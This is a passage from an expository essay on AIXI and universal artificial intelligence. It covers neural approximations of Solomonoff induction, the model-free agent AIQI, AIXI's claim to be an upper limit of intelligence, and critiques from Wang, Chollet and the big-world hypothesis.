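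The proof uses a single program that draws parameters at random, narrows them down as it runs, and prints data sampled from the model. The probability that it prints a given string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability a Bayesian using the model would assign. The program is one of those in Solomonoff's mixture, so the result follows from dominance. The theorem sets only an upper limit, and it covers prediction without actions.

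### Networks trained on random programs

Context-tree weighting is fast because its inventors found a shortcut for one class of models. No such shortcut exists for averaging over all programs, but a neural network might learn to imitate that average from examples. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on running time, and trained networks to predict the output.

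Solomonoff's mixture is, by definition, the best predictor on average for the output of random programs, so a network that gets close to the lowest possible log loss on such data must make nearly the same predictions. The network doesn't run any programs when it predicts, because all the searching happened during training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees, and large networks came close to the exact answer, which context-tree weighting provides. No exact answer is available for the output of random programs, but larger networks predicted that output better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. This suggests that networks can learn general methods of prediction, but it doesn't show how close they are to Solomonoff's mixture. Neth's objection that two approximations need not converge also applies to these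 networks.

In *Universal Pre-Training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025), Peter Bloem pre-trained networks on the output of random computations. He found that they then learned from real data faster and generalised better.

### Predicting reward without a model of the world

All the agents so far predict percepts and then work out which actions lead to reward. Many practical learning methods skip the first part and estimate directly how much reward will follow each action. In February 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first agent of this kind proven to behave close to optimally in general environments.

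AIQI adds up the discounted rewards of the next $H$ steps and rounds the total down to one of $M$ levels. Its hypotheses are return-predictors, rules that give the probability of each level for a given history and action. AIQI averages them in a Bayesian mixture ψ and estimates the value of action $a$ after history $h$ as

$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid ha)$$

It then takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability τ it picks a random action instead. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

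The rewards that follow an action take $H$ steps to arrive, so AIQI can't check its latest predictions immediately. It therefore uses $N$ separate mixtures that take turns, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each makes a prediction only once every $N$ steps, and by then the result of its previous prediction is known.

AIQI chooses only its next action, but it can still behave well in the long term because its estimates converge to the true value of its own policy, including the actions it will take later. If no single change of action could improve a policy after any history, the policy is already optimal. AIQI's random actions keep correcting its estimates for actions it would otherwise avoid, whereas Self-AIXI could leave those estimates wrong.

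With suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within ε of the best policy from the current history, with probability 1, in every environment of its class. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this in the class of all computable environments for any ε below 1/4. But the settings are demanding. For ε = 0.1 and a geometric discount of 0.99, the theorem requires at most one random choice in 10,000 steps, 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps, and about 1,300 mixtures.

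The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the rule that correctly predicts the returns of AIQI's own policy. This is hard to satisfy because the policy itself depends on the mixtures. AIQI has this problem even when it is alone, whereas AIXI has it only when its environment contains agents like itself. A class defined using a reflective oracle meets the requirement, but such an oracle is not computable, so the version of AIQI with the guarantee still cannot be run.

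AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from somebody else's behaviour. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 if the player presses button 1 at every step of a round, 0.3 if the player starts with any other button, and 0 if the player starts with button 1 but later presses another. AIQI watches a player who, after starting with button 1, keeps pressing it to the end only 15 percent of the time. It learns that starting with button 1 brings 0.15 on average and starting with another button brings 0.3, so it prefers another button. An agent that had learned the rules would press button 1 throughout and get 1. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a history if any policy can, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that this is not true of AIQI.

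The same paper combined AIQI with context-tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three, because it does not have to simulate futures before every action.

The comparison favours AIQI in some ways. MC-AIXI-CTW ran with 200 simulations per action, and only 40 in the grid, to save time, while Veness and colleagues had used 500 in training. It also ran for only 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for AIQI. MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally with far more computing time, so the experiment shows that AIQI needs less computing time on small problems, but not that it ends up playing better.

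## AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence

AIXI is also a reference point for machines far more capable than the programs that play Kuhn poker. *From AGI to ASI*, published by Google DeepMind in June 2026 and since revised, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Its fourteen authors include Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, as well as Laurent Orseau and Cole Wyeth, who proved some of the negative results about AIXI.

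The report places machine intelligence on a continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a rough standard, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The continuum ends at Universal AI, meaning AIXI, which no machine can reach but increasingly powerful ones could approach.

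The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, a weighted average of an agent's reward over all computable environments. The score depends on the universal machine that sets the weights. Nobody can compute the score, and *From AGI to ASI* uses it only to give the informal labels some grounding.

### A maximum that follows from the definition

AIXI is an upper limit in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It does not get the highest reward in every environment, as *From AGI to ASI* points out. In the earlier two-door example, AIXI goes left and gets no reward in environment R, where an agent that always goes right gets the full reward.

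AIXI is the upper limit by definition, because it is the policy that maximises the weighted average that the score measures. The same would be true of the best policy under any other weights. If all the weight went to chess against one particular opponent, the agent that played best against that opponent would be the upper limit. Few people would call that a limit on intelligence, so calling AIXI one requires a separate argument that this particular average measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter made that argument in *Universal Intelligence* by collecting informal definitions from experts and extracting their common features.

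In 2009 Hutter compared AIXI to Laplace's rule and to John Gittins's solution of the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. All three are optimal by construction if one accepts their priors. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with the fully informed agent AIμ measure how much harder it is to act well in an unknown environment, and do not show that AIXI is optimal.

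*From AGI to ASI* also credits AIXI with the highest possible data efficiency, because Solomonoff's predictor has the lowest total error on average over computable environments. For log loss, this too follows from the definition, since no predictor does better on average than a mixture on data drawn from that mixture. Solomonoff's limit of $K(\mu)$ bits is stronger because it applies to every source separately, but AIXI has no comparable guarantee for reward.

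AIXI is a learning method, so its counterpart in a present-day system is a network's architecture together with its training method. A fair comparison with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular benchmark. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the set of tasks broadens.

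A short calculation shows how broad the set must be. Suppose the tasks in it carry a share $W$ of the total weight, and a specialist's average reward on them exceeds AIXI's by δ. AIXI has the highest overall average, so it must make up the difference on the remaining tasks, where its lead cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$W\delta\le 1-W,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\le\frac{1-W}{W}$$

If the set has 99 percent of the weight, the specialist can lead by at most about 0.01. At 90 percent the limit is about 0.11, and at 50 percent or less this argument gives no limit.

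Breadth here means prior weight, not the number of tasks. In the earlier illustration, the laws and starting state of our universe took 200 bits to describe. The programs that begin with that description together have only about $2^{-200}$ of the weight. The tasks that people care about may therefore have a negligible share at the start, however many there are. AIXI can outperform specialists on those tasks only if the training data have shifted its weights towards worlds like ours.

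The upper limit also ignores computing time. If an environment displayed the product of two 1,000-digit primes and gave a reward for naming the smaller one, AIXI would answer at the next step once it had learned the rule, because its formula has no penalty for computation. No existing computer could do this. *From AGI to ASI* lists the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information and the difficulty of some computations among the limits on any superintelligence. AIXI's score is an upper limit on what an agent could achieve with the data it has, but it reflects none of these other limits, so the best machine that physics allows might fall far short of it.

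The claim does not cover every world. No environment in AIXI's class contains a copy of AIXI, so its high average across that class does not rule out that another kind of agent would earn more reward in a world that does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a probable copy, for example, AIXI would defect, while an agent that treated its own choice as evidence expected more from cooperating. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges this gap and cites the framework that uses a single prior over both agent and world as a recent remedy.

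### Intelligence under pressure of time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that an agent with unlimited computing power lacks a defining feature of intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge if it has no procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it lacks the computing power to run such a procedure.

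Wang turns this into three requirements. The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it must manage on its own. It must work in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must be open to tasks of any content, including those beyond its present skills, and to information that contradicts its beliefs. AIXI does not know its environment, but it has unlimited memory and can finish any calculation before its next action.

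Wang uses "adaptation" to mean an attempt, which may fail. A system that adjusts to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes adaptation as a matter of effort more than outcome. The Legg-Hutter score depends only on outcomes. An agent that goes through the right-hand door for no reason gets full credit in environment R, although averaging over many environments removes most such luck.

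Wang judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but doubts that it does well on the other two. People do not usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility and picking the best, which is essentially what AIXI does. Every intelligence test he knows of also has a time limit, stated or implied.

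Legg and Hutter called limits on resources either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also argued that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

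Wang replied in his book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that every theory, including his own, leaves out details, but that one which leaves out a defining feature of its subject no longer has much to do with that subject. He added that a system with limited resources does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow.

The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but not against taking time into account. An examiner would hesitate to give equal marks to two students if one had taken an hour and the other a year. Common usage therefore supports each side in some cases. *On the universal definition of intelligence* reports that in a survey Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis published in 2018, 56 percent of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the eight alternatives. A reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*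 (2020), suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would match how people speak of animals and human experts.

Wang also objects, less convincingly, that if a computable probability distribution describes the environment, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. Yet each percept in AIXI's framework may depend on everything the agent has done. The agent cannot change the program that describes its world, just as people cannot change the laws of physics, but that program can describe a world in which the agent builds a bridge and crosses it a year later.

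The definition of intelligence also determines whether a continuum beyond human intelligence makes sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang accepts that machines will probably surpass people, because he sees no limit to how far that set can grow. If it is a set of general principles for dealing with problems, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than a person but is intelligent in the same sense, and Wang sees no room for a superintelligence beyond human comprehension. On this second view, AIXI would be a different kind of system, and its score would not be the top of the scale on which people and machines differ.

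### Counting the cost of a skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Across a range of tasks, his formula roughly divides the difficulty of generalising from the system's experience by the sum of that experience and the system's prior knowledge. A chess program with a large store of prepared moves may beat a child who learned the game yesterday, but the child may have acquired more skill relative to the information available.

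Fast learning raises the Legg-Hutter score only because slow learners miss out on reward while they learn. Suppose one agent earns 0.90 per step after 100 steps of practice, and another earns 0.95 after 10,000. Over a million steps, the second earns about 940,000 even if it earns nothing while practising, and the first earns about 900,000. If every step counts equally, the second agent gets the higher Legg-Hutter score. Chollet's measure may well give the first a higher score, because it reached nearly the same skill with a hundredth of the experience.

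AIXI also has some strengths by Chollet's standard. Hutter describes it as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, so little prior knowledge would count against it. Solomonoff's predictor also needs little data if the source has a short program. But AIXI maximises reward, not the ratio of skill to information used, so it is not by definition at the top of Chollet's scale.

Chollet also wants an intelligent agent to cope with tasks that its developers did not foresee. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) broadly accepts his requirement that an agent adapt to "unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains", but understands adaptation much as Wang does. The average over all computable environments includes unforeseen tasks, but it makes no deduction for what the agent knew beforehand or how much computation it used.

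### Worlds that resemble ours

People and animals face only a small fraction of the environments a program could generate. In their world, unsupported objects fall, things continue to exist when out of sight, and food that was safe yesterday is usually safe today. The universal prior favors environments with shorter programs, whether or not they resemble this world. An agent with suitable instincts can therefore do better here than AIXI, even though AIXI does better on average across all computable environments, weighted by that prior.

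Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. It would need a teacher at first, much as the young of higher animals need care, because "otherwise it would simply run out of battery". Suppose that one of 1,024 equally simple sequences of movements connects the robot to its charger, and that its battery lasts for 100 attempts. With no other evidence, AIXI has about a 10 percent chance of finding the right sequence in time. A much simpler machine with the right movements built in always succeeds, because its designer has supplied the ten bits of knowledge needed to identify the sequence. In this world, that knowledge helps the machine more than a perfect learning method would.

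*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges the criticism that the average covers worlds that do not matter in practice, and considers narrowing the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. Including only those tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, because the best agent for a smaller set of tasks is generally not AIXI. A softer approach gives them more weight, for instance by choosing a universal machine on which they have shorter programs. Both approaches require someone to decide which worlds matter, a decision the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

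Another reply is to keep the universal prior and treat inherited or trained knowledge as an earlier part of the history. AIXI receives a long record of our world before anyone measures its performance. By Bayes' rule, its posterior at the end of that record then serves as a better-informed prior.

The limit on log loss shows how this helps. If the true environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the mixture's total log loss over the agent's whole life can exceed that of the true environment's predictions by at most 1,000 bits. If 990 bits of that excess built up during the record, at most 10 more can follow, whatever happens. In the charger example, one successful demonstration could supply the ten bits the robot lacked.

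Starting AIXI with a record of experience answers the complaint that it is unfair to compare an inexperienced AIXI with an educated person or a trained network. It also weakens the objection about the narrow range of environments, since AIXI will give more weight after the record to environments that behave like ours. It does less to answer Chollet, because the record is itself experience, and a system that needs a longer record to reach the same skill is less efficient by his measure.

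Evolution also left no record of actions and percepts that anyone could give to AIXI. Genes contain only some of evolution's results. AIXI could receive a genome as an observation, but it would have to learn what the genome means.

Even a complete record might not correct AIXI's beliefs about actions that nobody in the record took. If everyone in the record obeyed the rule that Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior enforces, the record would not weaken that prior.

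### An agent inside a larger world

The reply about earlier history assumes that the agent can store and use all of it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment usually has a fixed size, so a large enough agent could in principle outgrow it. In Universal AI, both the agent and the environment are unlimited. The paper studies a limited agent inside an unlimited environment.

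Lewandowski and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life as an example of such an environment. Its grid of cells can carry out any computation, and each cell's next state depends only on the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. An agent is a machine running in a finite region of the grid, with some cells for input, some for output and others for memory. They prove that the machine is related to the rest of the grid as an ordinary agent is to a partially observable environment with infinitely many states. A larger region gives the agent more capacity, but always less than the environment has.

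An example shows how limited memory changes the best way to behave. Suppose a source has a fixed list of 10,000 coin flips. It prints each result 100 times in a row and returns to the start of the list after a million bits. Solomonoff's predictor, with unlimited memory, guesses wrong about 5,000 times on its first pass because the flips are random. It makes some more mistakes while it learns the pattern, and none after that.

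A predictor with a single bit of memory cannot learn the list, but it can store the latest bit and predict that the next one will be the same. It is then right about 99.5 percent of the time and makes about 5,000 mistakes on every pass through the list. Unlike the large predictor, which learns the list permanently, it has to keep updating its memory. If it stopped, it would be right only half the time.

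Lewandowski and colleagues want a goal that makes this kind of continual learning necessary for every agent, however large. They propose "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. An agent has to divide its limited capacity between making its behaviour more complex and predicting it better. An agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums of their inputs, sustained more of it as they grew.

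Lewandowski and colleagues chose a goal that rewards endless learning, much as Legg and Hutter chose a score that AIXI maximises, so the result does not show that every useful goal demands it. Their argument about size is stronger, because every physical agent is part of a larger world whatever its goal. They also measure complexity with the environment itself as the universal machine. This means the theorist doesn't have to choose a machine arbitrarily, but an agent that did not know its environment could not use the same machine to set its prior.

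### Bounded agents as approximations

Defenders reply that researchers can study limited agents as approximations to AIXI. Hutter regards existing approaches to AI as such approximations and argues that this gives a more coherent view of the field. *From AGI to ASI* applies the idea to language models. Training a large network to predict vast amounts of text can count as a limited form of Solomonoff induction, and adding search and planning roughly supplies AIXI's other component. The report suggests from this that present methods could achieve a lot, but calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

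In the example with the list of coin flips, the reply works if memory can keep growing. Once a predictor has a little more than 10,000 bits, it can store the whole list and stop making mistakes, so larger predictors approach the unlimited one. If the source's list is always longer than the predictor can store, the predictor keeps making mistakes. Wang's claim that limited systems need not converge to unlimited ones is therefore strongest in a world that is always bigger than the agent.

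An approximation's design can also differ greatly from AIXI's. Nothing in AIXI's formula suggests that a predictor with one bit of memory should store the latest bit. Wang argued in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) that minor revisions of the traditional models cannot produce a theory for agents with insufficient resources. The computation needed to approximate AIXI directly supports his argument to some extent. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence.

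One compromise is to keep AIXI's score but apply it only to programs that a particular machine can run. The highest-scoring program would be the most intelligent agent for that machine. This resembles Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, in which an agent behaves as successfully as its information and computing resources allow. Wang objects that his own reasoning system, NARS, assembles each solution from parts under unpredictable time pressure, rather than selecting a program from a given set. The objection seems weak, because a program that assembles solutions is itself one of the programs the machine can run. The compromise resolves the complaint that AIXI ignores limited resources, but not Chollet's objection or the one about unfamiliar worlds, because the score is still the same average over computable environments.

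### An ideal that nobody can build

AIXI's defenders think an ideal can be useful even if it can't be built. Hutter compares AIXI to minimax, which plays a game by working through every continuation to the end, assuming the opponent always makes the best reply. Minimax is infeasible for most interesting games, but most game-playing programs approximate it by looking some way ahead and estimating the rest. He also compares AIXI to a theory of everything in physics, which would be valuable even if nobody could calculate most of its consequences.

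These comparisons show that AIXI's uncomputability doesn't make it worthless, but they give weaker support to the claim that AIXI is the right ideal. The rules of chess determine who has won, so there is no dispute about what a chess program should approximate. Wang and Chollet disagree with Legg and Hutter about what an intelligent machine should approximate. Minimax also shaped many game-playing programs, while AIXI theory, as *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges, has arguably not been the main influence on modern AI.

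*From AGI to ASI* suggests comparing AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine. But thermodynamics does give limits that an engineer can calculate. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 40 percent of that heat into work, so an engineer whose engine reaches 30 percent knows how much room is left for improvement. Nobody can do the same with AIXI, because no program can compute the exact score of AIXI or of the machine under test, and both scores change with the choice of universal machine.

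AIXI is more useful as a guide to what a general agent has to do than as an upper limit. Such an agent must predict an unfamiliar environment, plan for distant rewards and decide how much to explore. The design of the agent that learned to play Pac-Man using suffix trees began with this division of the problem, and researchers can use it without knowing how far any machine is from the limit. They would still need another theory to decide which calculations an agent should skip when time is short, and Wang considers that decision a large part of intelligence.
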